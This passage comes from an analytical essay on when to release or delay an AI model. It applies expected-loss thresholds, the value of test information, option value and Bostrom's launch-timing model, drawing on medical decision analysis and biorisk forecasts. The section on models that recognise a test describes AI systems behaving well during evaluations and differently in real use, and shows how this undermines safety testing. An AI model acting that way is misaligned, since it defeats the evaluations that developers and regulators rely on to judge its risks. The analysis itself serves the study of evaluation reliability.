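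The essay also describes a retailer who hears that people have 1.97 legs on average and orders lopsided trousers. The retailer should use the most common number of legs instead, because trousers that nearly fit are useless. But the expected loss from a release rises in proportion to the probability of harm, so a small chance that this probability is high should count in proportion to both the chance and the probability.

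Bates makes a stronger case about what to do with the distribution. The essay recommends spending much more to find out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a separate strategy for each case. That is sensible if we can find out before the decision has to be made. Bates does not consider a low risk negligible. The essay compares 1.6% to the chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, a risk Bates would think hard about accepting.

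### When inputs move together

Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Suppose, for example, that each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, the mean probability of the whole chain is 0.5⁶, or 1.6% (the match with Bates's figure is a coincidence). Now suppose that one underlying fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, makes all six probabilities high or all six low. Half the time the chain has a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the rest of the time its probability is almost zero. The mean is then 27%, although the forecast for each step alone is unchanged.

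Bates tested the result by using only the answers of self-described experts, by substituting estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and by shortening the chain to four steps. With either of the first two changes, the share of results below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. None of these checks removes the problem of correlation. Bates left that correction to a better statistician, though early experiments suggested that the problem does not invalidate the result.

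Correlation can also mislead the developer in the release case. So far the harm has cost $10 billion on average whether the model turns out to be mild, with a 0.5% probability of harm, or severe, with a 12% probability. Suppose instead that it would cost $5 billion in the mild case and $30 billion in the severe one. The mean of L is still 0.8 × $5 billion + 0.2 × $30 billion = $10 billion. The expected harm from releasing now is much higher:

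0.8 × 0.5% × $5bn + 0.2 × 12% × $30bn = $740m

Multiplying the two means gives only $280 million. With the correct figure, delaying has an expected loss of $470 million and is better by $270 million, nearly seven times the margin in the original case.

The break-even rule still works if L is the average cost of the harm when it happens. If harm happens, there is an 86% chance that the model was the severe kind, so the average cost is $26.4 billion. The threshold is then about 0.76%, and the expected loss is 2.8% of $26.4 billion, or $740 million. The $10 billion was an average over all models, most of which would never do harm.

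A correlation can also favour release. If the harm would cost $12 billion in the mild case and $2 billion in the severe one, the mean is again $10 billion, but the expected harm is only $96 million. A delay that halved the expected harm would save $48 million, which would not justify its $100 million cost.

The effectiveness of delay can also vary between cases. Three months of work might remove 60% of the harm from a mild model but only 10% from a severe one, whose flaws are harder to fix. Those figures average 50%, but with L back at $10 billion in both cases, the delay would prevent only $48 million of the $280 million in expected harm, so the true r is about 17%. The developer should release. Analysts can avoid these errors by asking experts for p, L and r separately in each case, multiplying within the case, and averaging only at the end.

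### How wrong the evidence must be

Threshold analysis works backwards from the decision to find how large an error would change it. The analyst then only has to judge whether an error that large is plausible, rather than starting with a range for each input as in the methods above.

*Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to medical guidelines. A guideline panel often has to choose among many treatments that no single trial has compared, so statisticians combine the available trials into a network and estimate all the differences together. Panels commonly judge such evidence with GRADE, which rates its quality from high to very low. Poor evidence does little harm if the panel would recommend the same treatment without it. Phillippo and colleagues object that the ratings help a panel judge how far to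 trust each estimate, but not whether an error in it would change the recommendation.

In their alternative, the analyst calculates how far the estimate for each comparison between treatments could move in either direction before the recommendation changed, and which treatment would then be recommended. The range within which the recommendation stays the same is called the invariant interval. The panel then considers whether the true value could lie outside this interval, using the statistical margin of error to account for chance and its own judgement to account for bias.

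One example from Phillippo and colleagues is a British guideline on social anxiety, which drew on 100 studies of 41 treatments. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine appeared most effective. Only five of the 84 direct comparisons between treatments could change the recommendation if they were wrong by less than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers consider a large effect. In all five cases, the new recommendation would be cognitive therapy, the second-ranked treatment. Trials may also exaggerate the benefits of psychological therapies when patients know which treatment they are getting. This exaggeration would have to be at least 1.54 standard deviations to change the recommendation, and an exaggeration that large would mean that most of the therapies were actually harmful. Phillippo and colleagues judged the recommendation robust.

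A guideline on preventing migraine was more sensitive to error. The panel recommended any drug that reduced headaches by at least half a day a month compared with a placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified. An error of 0.09 days a month, or about two hours, in a single comparison would have added a fourth, and the statistical uncertainty was much larger. Trials tend to exaggerate a drug's advantage over a placebo, but several of the smallest errors that would have changed the recommendations were in the opposite direction, so Phillippo and colleagues thought bias of the usual kind was unlikely to change the decision. The GRADE ratings were unrelated to how large an error was needed to change the recommendations.

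The same procedure is easy to apply to the original release case, in which the delay prevents $140 million of expected harm at a cost of $100 million:

| Input | Estimate | Value at which release becomes better | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (p) | 2.8% | Below 2% | −29% |
| Cost of the harm (L) | $10bn | Below $7.1bn | −29% |
| Effectiveness of delay (r) | 50% | Below 36% | −29% |
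| Cost of the delay (C) | $100m | Above $140m | +40% |

An error in any one input would change the decision only if it ran in a particular direction. A harm costing more than $10 billion, for instance, would strengthen the case for delay. Errors in several inputs can also combine, so each can be smaller and still matter. If p, L and r were all about 11% too high, delay would have no advantage.

No developer could claim to know any of these figures to within 29%, so the recommendation to delay is fragile by the standard of the medical examples. This fragility matters little when the errors are small. If the true probability were 1.8%, the developer would lose only $10 million by delaying. A decision deserves close scrutiny when an error is both plausible and expensive. For example, if the delay turned out to cost $300 million instead of $100 million, the developer would lose $160 million by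 delaying.

### Forecasts of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates for a series of hypothetical advances in AI and safeguards against them. A decision to delay a deployment requires conditional forecasts of this kind.

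| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, companies would keep their leading models' weights private, so that nobody could run altered copies, and would defend the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving forbidden help). The governments of major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

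The institute did not ask whether anyone should delay a release. Using its figures for that purpose requires several further assumptions:

- The model awaiting release would enable half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and no other available system would.
- Releasing now would mean a year of use without the safeguards. Delaying for three months would put them all in place first, and the forecasts for 2028 apply to that year of use.
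- The delay would cost $100 million, as in the release case.
- An epidemic would cost $1 trillion.
- The median forecasts can stand in for means.

The $1 trillion is close to the value of 100,000 lives at the rate Righetti uses, about $8 million each. In a later survey, the same institute also treated $1 trillion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

On these assumptions, the safeguards lower the probability of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. With damage of $1 trillion, they prevent an expected $8.5 billion of harm. The $100 million delay would break even at an epidemic probability of about 0.015% ($100 million divided by 68% of $1 trillion), and the forecast of 1.25% is 85 times that. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cost $8 billion, or if an epidemic did only $12 billion of damage.

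Some of the people surveyed would say that these forecasts are wrong by a factor of 85, though few forecasts are wrong by that much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the later survey of 77 forecasters. Their median forecast for a large epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or lower, at least 60 times less. Someone at 0.005% who scaled down the other forecasts in proportion would expect the delay to prevent about $140 million of harm, and would still narrowly favour it.

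The added assumptions are much weaker than the forecasts. The most doubtful is that the model would give novices this ability. The later survey accompanied a trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could explain. After learning this, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median forecast for an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.2%.

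Forecasters had made the opposite error about test scores. Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Together, the results suggest that success on a written test is poor evidence that a model can guide a novice through hands-on work. A developer whose model passes the test therefore can't assume it faces the 1.25% scenario, though models have improved since the trial and a new one might put it in that scenario.

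The other assumptions are generous to delay as well. A developer cannot bring in a law on DNA screening by waiting three months. The safeguards might also arrive soon after an early release, in which case the delay would prevent much less than a year of unprotected use. And a rival's model might already offer some of the same help. Moderate doubts on these points add up quickly:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Expected harm prevented |
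|---|---|
| As first stated | $8.5bn |
| A 10% chance that the model gives novices the ability | $850m |
| Safeguards arrive three months after an early release | $213m |
| Other systems would cause half of the same harm | $106m |

The delay is now barely worth its cost, even though the experts' forecasts have not changed. If the delay cost $200 million, or if the forecasts were twice as high as they should be, the developer should release now.

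Two of the assumptions err in the other direction. The mean forecast is probably above the median, since a few people usually give very high figures. More importantly, $1 trillion is the cost of an epidemic that only just qualifies. Righetti puts the likely toll at 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. At his cost per death, that toll would amount to about $21 trillion. The delay in the last row of the table would then prevent $2.2 billion of expected harm, more than 20 times its cost.

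The decision therefore depends much more on the size of an epidemic and on what this particular model adds than on whether the experts should have said 1.25% or half of that. More trials could show whether the model helps novices in a laboratory, but not how many people an epidemic would kill. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' median probability of an epidemic would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

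## What further testing is worth

The developer in the release case should delay at its forecast of 2.8%. A test could still be worth its cost, because the model is either mild (0.5%) or severe (12%). Without a test, the developer has an 80% chance of spending $100 million to hold back a mild model. A test might show that the model is mild before the developer spends the money.

### Knowing which kind of model it is

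The expected losses for each kind of model are:

| | Mild model (80%) | Severe model (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $50m | $1,200m |
| Delay | $125m | $700m |

A developer that can't tell whether its model is mild or severe should delay, and its expected loss is $240 million, as before. If it could find out first, it would release a mild model and delay a severe one, and its expected loss would be 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $700 million = $180 million.

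The $60 million difference is the value of perfect information, which is how much the expected loss falls if the developer learns the truth before deciding. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper bound on what any survey or investigation is worth. If a contractor offered to test the model for $70 million, the developer could refuse without asking how accurate the tests were.

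All of the $60 million comes from mild models. The developer would delay a severe model anyway, so learning that its model is severe saves nothing. There is an 80% chance that the model is mild, and learning this would save $75 million.

"Perfect" information here means knowing the right probability, not whether the harm will happen. No test of a model can reveal the latter. Knowing it would be worth about $97 million, because a decision-maker could then delay only in the 2.8% of cases where release would lead to the harm.

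### A test that makes mistakes

Real tests are imperfect, and analysts call the expected benefit of an imperfect test the value of sample information. Suppose a test flags 80% of severe models and wrongly flags 10% of mild ones. The test would then flag 24% of models (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%). Two-thirds of flagged models are severe, so the mean probability of harm after a flag is 8.2%. Only about 5% of models that pass are severe, so the mean after a pass is 1.1%. The 2% threshold lies between these figures, so the developer should delay after a flag and release after a pass.

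| Model and result | Probability | Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, passes | 72% | Release | $50m |
| Mild, flagged | 8% | Delay | $125m |
| Severe, flagged | 16% | Delay | $700m |
| Severe, passes | 4% | Release | $1,200m |
| Average | | | $206m |

The test lowers the expected loss from $240 million to $206 million, so it is worth $34 million before its cost. Perfect information would be worth $60 million. The $26 million difference comes from the test's mistakes, with $20 million from missed severe models and $6 million from false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would add $10 million to the test's value, more than eliminating every false alarm would.

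In this case, expected harm to the public is higher if the developer follows the test ($182 million) than if it always delays ($140 million), because it releases most mild models early and a few severe ones by mistake. The saving comes from the expected cost of delay, which falls from $100 million to $24 million.

Testing instead lowers expected harm when the developer would otherwise release. If the mean forecast were 1.5%, releasing untested would cause $150 million in expected harm, and acting on the test result would reduce that to $106 million. A regulator who hears that a company plans more testing therefore needs to know what the company would do without it.

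### Release, test or delay

A test has costs, including the cost of waiting for its results. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks. If the $100 million cost of a three-month delay builds up evenly, a two-week wait costs about $15 million. Suppose the developer's test has no other cost.

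Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test that carries its own risks. Pauker and Kassirer, whose treatment threshold matches the break-even rule, added testing to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

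To find both thresholds, an analyst compares the expected value of testing with that of each alternative. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* writes the value of testing as a sum over the four combinations of disease and test result, like those in the table above. With s for the chance that the model is severe, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

Release now: 50 + 1,150s

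Delay: 125 + 575s

Test first: 72.5 + 742.5s

In the last line, 72.5 is the expected loss from testing a model that is certainly mild. It combines the $15 million cost, a 90% chance of losing $50 million and a 10% chance of losing $125 million. The same calculation for a model that is certainly severe gives 815, which is 742.5 higher.

Releasing has the same expected loss as testing when s is 5.5%, and delaying has the same expected loss as testing when s is 31%. The mean probability of harm is 0.5% plus 11.5% of s, so these thresholds correspond to mean probabilities of about 1.1% and 4.1%.

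| Mean probability of harm | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1% | Release untested |
| 1.1% to 4.1% | Test, then release after a pass or delay after a flag |
| Above 4.1% | Delay untested |

At 2.8%, the developer should test. The expected loss with testing is $221 million, including the cost of the test. This is $19 million less than the expected loss from delaying without testing.

The test is worth most when the forecast is exactly at the 2% break-even probability. There it saves $46 million before its cost, so a test that cost more than that would never be worth buying. Even a free test would be useful only when the forecast is between about 0.7% and 5.1%, because outside that range neither result could move the forecast across 2%.

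Neither the group with the lowest forecast nor the group with the highest would buy the test. The 0.1% forecast is lower than even a mild model's probability of harm, so the first group would release. The 5% forecast is above the upper threshold, so the second group would delay, although a more accurate test might be worth buying at that forecast. The groups that disagree most therefore have the least use for this test, even though testing is often the natural proposal when people disagree about a release.

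### Testing again

In the worked case, the developer should not pay for a second test after either result. A model that passes the first test has a mean probability of harm just below the lower threshold, so the developer should release it. A flagged model has a mean of 8.2%, well above the upper threshold, so the developer should delay. Even if the flagged model then passed an independent repeat of the test, the mean would be 4%, and the developer should still delay. A developer that reruns a test until the model passes, and then releases it, is ignoring most of its evidence.

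This arithmetic assumes the second test is equally accurate whatever the result of the first. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter written for physicians, warns that researchers seldom check this assumption when they recommend a sequence of tests. The assumption is doubtful for AI models as well. If a severe model passes because the testers never tried one kind of attack, a second test by the same team will probably miss the same weakness. A different kind of test may therefore be worth more than a repeat, even if it is less accurate by itself.

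*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the accuracy of an AI system's advice from its value to the person receiving it. Accurate advice may be worth little to someone who already knows most of it, so it has to be assessed together with that person's own knowledge. A developer should likewise value a proposed test by how much it adds to the tests already done.

### Which uncertainty to study first

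The cost of the harm, the cost of the delay and the effectiveness of delay are uncertain too, and studying one of them might be a better use of money than testing the model. The value of perfect information puts them on a common scale. The sensitivity analysis gave each input two possible values, with chances that kept its average at the original estimate. Learning the true value of one input, with the others still uncertain, would be worth the following amounts:

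| What the developer learns | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm (0.5% or 12%) | $60m |
| Cost of the harm ($2bn or $50bn) | $60m |
| Cost of the delay ($50m or $300m) | $32m |
| Effectiveness of delay (25% or 80%) | $16m |
| All four | $74m |

Suppose the developer could learn the cost of the delay before deciding. If it were $50 million, the developer would delay as planned and the information would be worth nothing. If it were $300 million, which has a 20% chance, the developer would release instead and save $160 million. The expected value of the information is therefore 20% of $160 million, or $32 million.

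The four separate values add up to $168 million, more than twice the value of knowing everything, because learning one input can make the others less useful to know. For example, once the developer knows that a model is mild, it will usually release it regardless of the other inputs. The developer should therefore recalculate the value of each remaining study after every result.

Developers probably give too little attention to the cost of the harm. Knowing that cost would be worth as much as knowing the probability, and an economic study might cost much less than two weeks of lost sales. The study might also run while engineers finish the model, so that it delays nothing. But the cost of an unprecedented harm may be impossible to estimate precisely, and a study that left the range at $2 billion to $50 billion would be worth nothing.

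The same method can estimate the value of a laboratory trial of biological risk. On the most doubtful set of assumptions applied to the biosecurity forecasts, there was a 10% chance that the model would enable novices to make a virus, and a $100 million delay prevented $106 million of expected harm. A perfect test would have a 90% chance of showing that the model lacked this ability, which would save the $100 million, so the test would be worth $90 million. But the trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, and a wait that long would cost about $62 million. The trial itself would therefore have to cost less than $30 million to be worthwhile, even if it gave a certain answer. Starting the trial before the model was finished, using an earlier version, would avoid much of the wait but provide weaker evidence about the model awaiting release.

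### When no result would change the decision

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises doctors to order a test only if its result could change the patient's treatment. Men with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, have about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it only to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat the patient after either result.

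A developer that doesn't bear most of the harm may be in a similar position. Suppose again that it would pay for only a tenth of the harm, which raised its private threshold to 20%. Even if it knew that its model was severe, it would expect to lose $120 million by releasing and $160 million by delaying. No test result would persuade it to delay, so the test is worth nothing to the developer, although it is worth $34 million to society. Requiring such a developer to run tests would not change its decision unless the regulator also required it to delay after a bad result.

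Companies may also run tests without first deciding how they would act on the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger a specific action, such as a redesign or a decision not to ship. A developer that writes this down before testing can check whether the test has any value. If every outcome leads to release, the developer can skip the test. Writing it down also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the launch date is close.

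### When the result says little about harm

The calculations so far assume that the test catches 80% of severe models, but in practice the developer would have to estimate that rate. If the true rate were below 61%, the test would not be worth its $15 million cost. Below 46%, it would be worth nothing, because the developer should delay whatever the result.

Medical researchers measure a test's error rates by giving many patients both the test and a more definitive procedure, but their estimates still vary widely. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of whether CT scans can detect the spread of lung cancer within the chest. Across these studies, the scans found 29% to 95% of the cases and gave false alarms in 2% to 54% of the patients without such spread. Early studies can overstate a test's accuracy by comparing very sick patients with healthy volunteers.

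AI developers have a harder problem because they have no definitive testing procedure and no large collection of models known to be dangerous. They could build dangerous models for practice, but flaws that engineers add on purpose may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

An evaluation also measures harm only indirectly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how the inference from a benchmark score to a safe deployment can fail. The score may misrepresent the system's ability because the system found a shortcut or a fault in the test environment held it back. Even an accurate measure of ability may not predict what the system does in real use, where tasks last longer and people can help. An evaluation that records only success or failure can also miss dangerous behaviour during the task.

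The paper recommends examining logs of what the system did during the test, which costs far less than running more evaluations. In the release case, a review that raised the detection rate by even five percentage points would be worth $5 million.

METR's time horizons show how quickly models can exceed the range of a good measurement. To estimate the limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In March, METR (2026) had reported about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It also found that other reasonable ways of fitting a curve to recent models' results would lower their horizons by up to 35%.

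The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Whether the noise matters depends on the decision. If a developer had promised to delay any model with a horizon above three hours, it would have to delay this one, because the whole interval is above that limit. If the limit were 30 hours, which falls inside the interval, the developer would know little more than before.

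Even a precise horizon would be only an indirect measure of potential harm. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A long horizon on software tasks is some evidence that a model could help criminals break into networks, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

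### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. It also warns that models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would on similar tasks in real use. This change in behaviour is worse than ordinary noise if the models most likely to cause harm are also the ones that behave well when tested. Running more tasks reduces noise, but it won't expose a model that recognises every task as a test and behaves well on it.

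Suppose that half of the severe models the test would otherwise flag recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The detection rate then falls from 80% to 40%. A developer that doesn't know this will still release every model that passes. Its expected loss is $246 million before the cost of the test and $261 million after it, which is $21 million worse than delaying without any test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. This value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the signal, but a developer that trusts a bad test can still end up worse off than if it hadn't run the test.

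A developer that knew the true detection rate, however, would not buy the test, because it would delay after either result. Even after a pass, the mean probability of harm would be 2.1%, still above the threshold. A fail would be informative, though, because it would raise the mean to over 6%. A developer can therefore consistently take a failed test seriously and give little weight to a passed one, provided that mild models rarely fail.

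Developers can try to make tests harder for the model to recognise, but they may not know how well they have succeeded. Observing the model in real use avoids much of this problem, and a staged release exposes fewer people during that period. But some of the harm may be impossible to undo by the time developers see it.

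## How long to wait when some steps cannot be undone

The break-even rule compares releasing now with one fixed delay. It leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has option value if useful information is on its way, because a developer can still release a model it has held back but cannot undo a permanent release.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects such as building on a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should go ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by a margin that reflects the value of what they could learn, and act on, by waiting.

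### The size of the margin

Suppose the developer in the release case had forecast 1.8% instead of 2.8%. The expected loss would be $180 million from releasing now and $190 million from delaying, so the break-even rule would favour release by $10 million.

Now suppose that three months of work will also show whether the model is mild or severe. The developer could then hold a severe model for another three months, again spending $100 million to halve the remaining harm. After the first delay, a severe model has a 6% probability of harm and an expected loss of $600 million. A second delay reduces this to $400 million, including the cost of the delay, and so saves $200 million. At a forecast of 1.8%, the model has an 11% chance of being severe, so the option to wait again is worth about $23 million. The developer should wait, because this exceeds the $10 million advantage of releasing now.

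Including this option lowers the threshold from 2% to about 1.6%. At the developer's forecast of 2.8%, the option is worth $40 million and doubles the advantage of delay.

A 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same reasoning standard in business investment. Tewari (2026) summarizes their rule in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*: a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should generally require more than a positive net present value. With Tewari's illustrative 10% discount rate and 2.5% growth rate, a firm using the standard formula would wait until a project is worth about 1.9 times its cost if the project's value fluctuates by 20% a year. If the value fluctuates by 40% a year, the threshold rises to about 2.9 times.

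Not every delay has option value. Tewari cites a warning from management research that a real option requires a later decision that could go either way. The $23 million value of waiting disappears if the developer will release in three months whatever it learns. It also disappears if the developer could withdraw the model at any time without harm or expense, because releasing now would then leave the same choice open.

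### Published weights and access the developer can withdraw

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own servers and let people use the model from there, in which case it can later shut the servers down. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, copy and alter them, but then it can't recall the downloaded copies.

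Suppose that withdrawing access would avert 80% of the harm in the release case. L then falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, and p* rises from 2% to 10%. At the forecast of 2.8%, the expected losses are:

| Type of release | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $280m | $240m |
| Access through the developer's servers | $56m | $128m |

The developer should therefore open its servers now and hold back the weights. It can publish the weights later if all goes well, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. The second outside group's forecast of 5% leads to the same decision. But if the developer knew that the model was severe, it should delay server access too, since 12% is above the 10% threshold.

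The 80% figure depends on someone noticing the harm in time. Withdrawal could stop a fraud that grows over several months, but not a pathogen that somebody had already made with the model's help. At 2.8%, immediate release on the developer's servers is the better choice only if withdrawal averts at least 29% of the harm. Thieves could also copy the weights, which would make the release irreversible.

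Some releases are hard to reverse in practice, even when reversal is technically possible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even if they turn out to harm learning. A company with millions of paying customers may find it similarly hard to switch off a product. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a release should decide beforehand what would trigger a withdrawal and who could order it.

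### What delay makes irreversible

Delay also has irreversible effects. If a model would have helped doctors save patients this winter, releasing it in the spring does not bring those patients back. A developer may also permanently lose its lead over rivals.

Deaths and lost sales during the three months already belong in C, and their permanence is no reason to count them again. But losing the lead can have consequences long after the delay. If waiting carried a 10% chance of permanently losing a position worth $400 million, the expected loss would cancel the $40 million option value. For the public, the loss matters only if the company that takes the lead is more careless or makes a worse product.

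Bostrom lists ways in which a pause on advanced AI could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might continue to improve during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a useful one later. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because whoever is in charge when it is due to end may have the same reasons for delay as before.

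The argument from option value therefore supports whichever action leaves more useful choices open. That action is not always delay, since a pause that officials could never lift would close off choices as surely as publishing the weights would.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper also models how long to wait before launching superintelligence, which goes beyond the now-or-never comparison behind his 97% cut-off. The model again counts only people alive today. It weighs the extra time researchers would have to make the launch safer against the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime.

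The basic version has three inputs:

- Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year.
- After a successful launch, the rate falls to one in 1,400 a year.
- The probability that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work progresses.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster falls by more than the share of people who die of ordinary causes that year. Suppose the risk is 20%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by two percentage points in the first year, while about 2.5% of people die, so waiting is already close to break-even. If safety work removes a fifth each year, the risk falls by four points in the first year, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

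Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the risk at which to launch:

Launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, and k is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.22 for a fall of 20% a year). Starting from a risk of 20%, Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% |
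|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9 months |

An early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If it is very slow, lives are lost during the wait and safety hardly improves. If it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and declines slowly. For example, with an initial risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years.

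Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future, usually lengthens the wait. Most of the gain from a successful launch is years that people would live centuries from now, whereas a disaster would kill them soon. With a discount rate of 3% a year and progress of 10%, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as it is now, the best wait falls to zero, because each year of waiting postpones a much better life. When the improvement in quality of life is large enough, a higher discount rate makes an early launch more attractive.

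### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Because a constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, Bostrom divides progress into phases. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He therefore expects weeks or months of rapid progress, then about a year of slower gains, then a long period of diminishing returns. In this model, the best plan is often to pause for between a few months and a few years after the system is ready. It can even be worth getting the system ready sooner, so that more time is spent when safety work is most productive.

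He also adds tests, which connect the model to option value. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at the time. One pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Under the best plan, the launch date then depends on the test results instead of being fixed, with an early launch if the system passes and a longer wait if it keeps failing.

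The advice to finish the system quickly and then pause depends on a burst of safety progress during the pause, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that the developer will be able to pause. Bostrom says that no developer now leads by more than a few months, so competition could end the pause just when it would be most useful. A developer that sped up expecting to pause, and then couldn't, would have given up the earlier safety work for nothing.

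### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to more basic features of the model and accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to avoid responsibility for his conclusions. If critics call them reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what follows from counting only existing people. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first and leave future generations for later.

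For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the initial risk from launching is 20% and falls by 20% a year, the same formula gives a wait of 17 years instead of three, by which time the risk is below 0.5%.

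Häggström also argues that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with an interest in their own long and pleasant lives. Many people care about descendants they will never meet. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, and Bostrom had already argued that people's stated preferences may not match their interests. But a planner who relies on that argument overrules the people whose lives are at stake, which Häggström calls paternalism.

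Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is close to Ronald Howard's view that nobody may impose a large risk on others without asking them. It is harder to say whose consent a delay needs. Some of the people who would die during the delay might have voted to go ahead, and a majority of younger and healthier people could outvote them.

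### Learning with time or learning from use

Bostrom assumes that safety work continues whether or not anyone is using the system. If people can discover the dangers only by using it, waiting achieves much less. Two economic models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions because they differ on this point.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, the harm appears at a random time, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. As time passes without bad news, people become more confident that the technology is safe. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that if it is, the harm has a 50% chance of appearing each year. After one year without harm, the probability that the technology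 is harmful falls to 11%, and after two it falls to 6%.

A planner should let a sector switch when the yearly gain in output is greater than the product of three things:

- the chance that the harm appears that year
- the chance that the sector would then be stuck
- the loss from being stuck, which includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced

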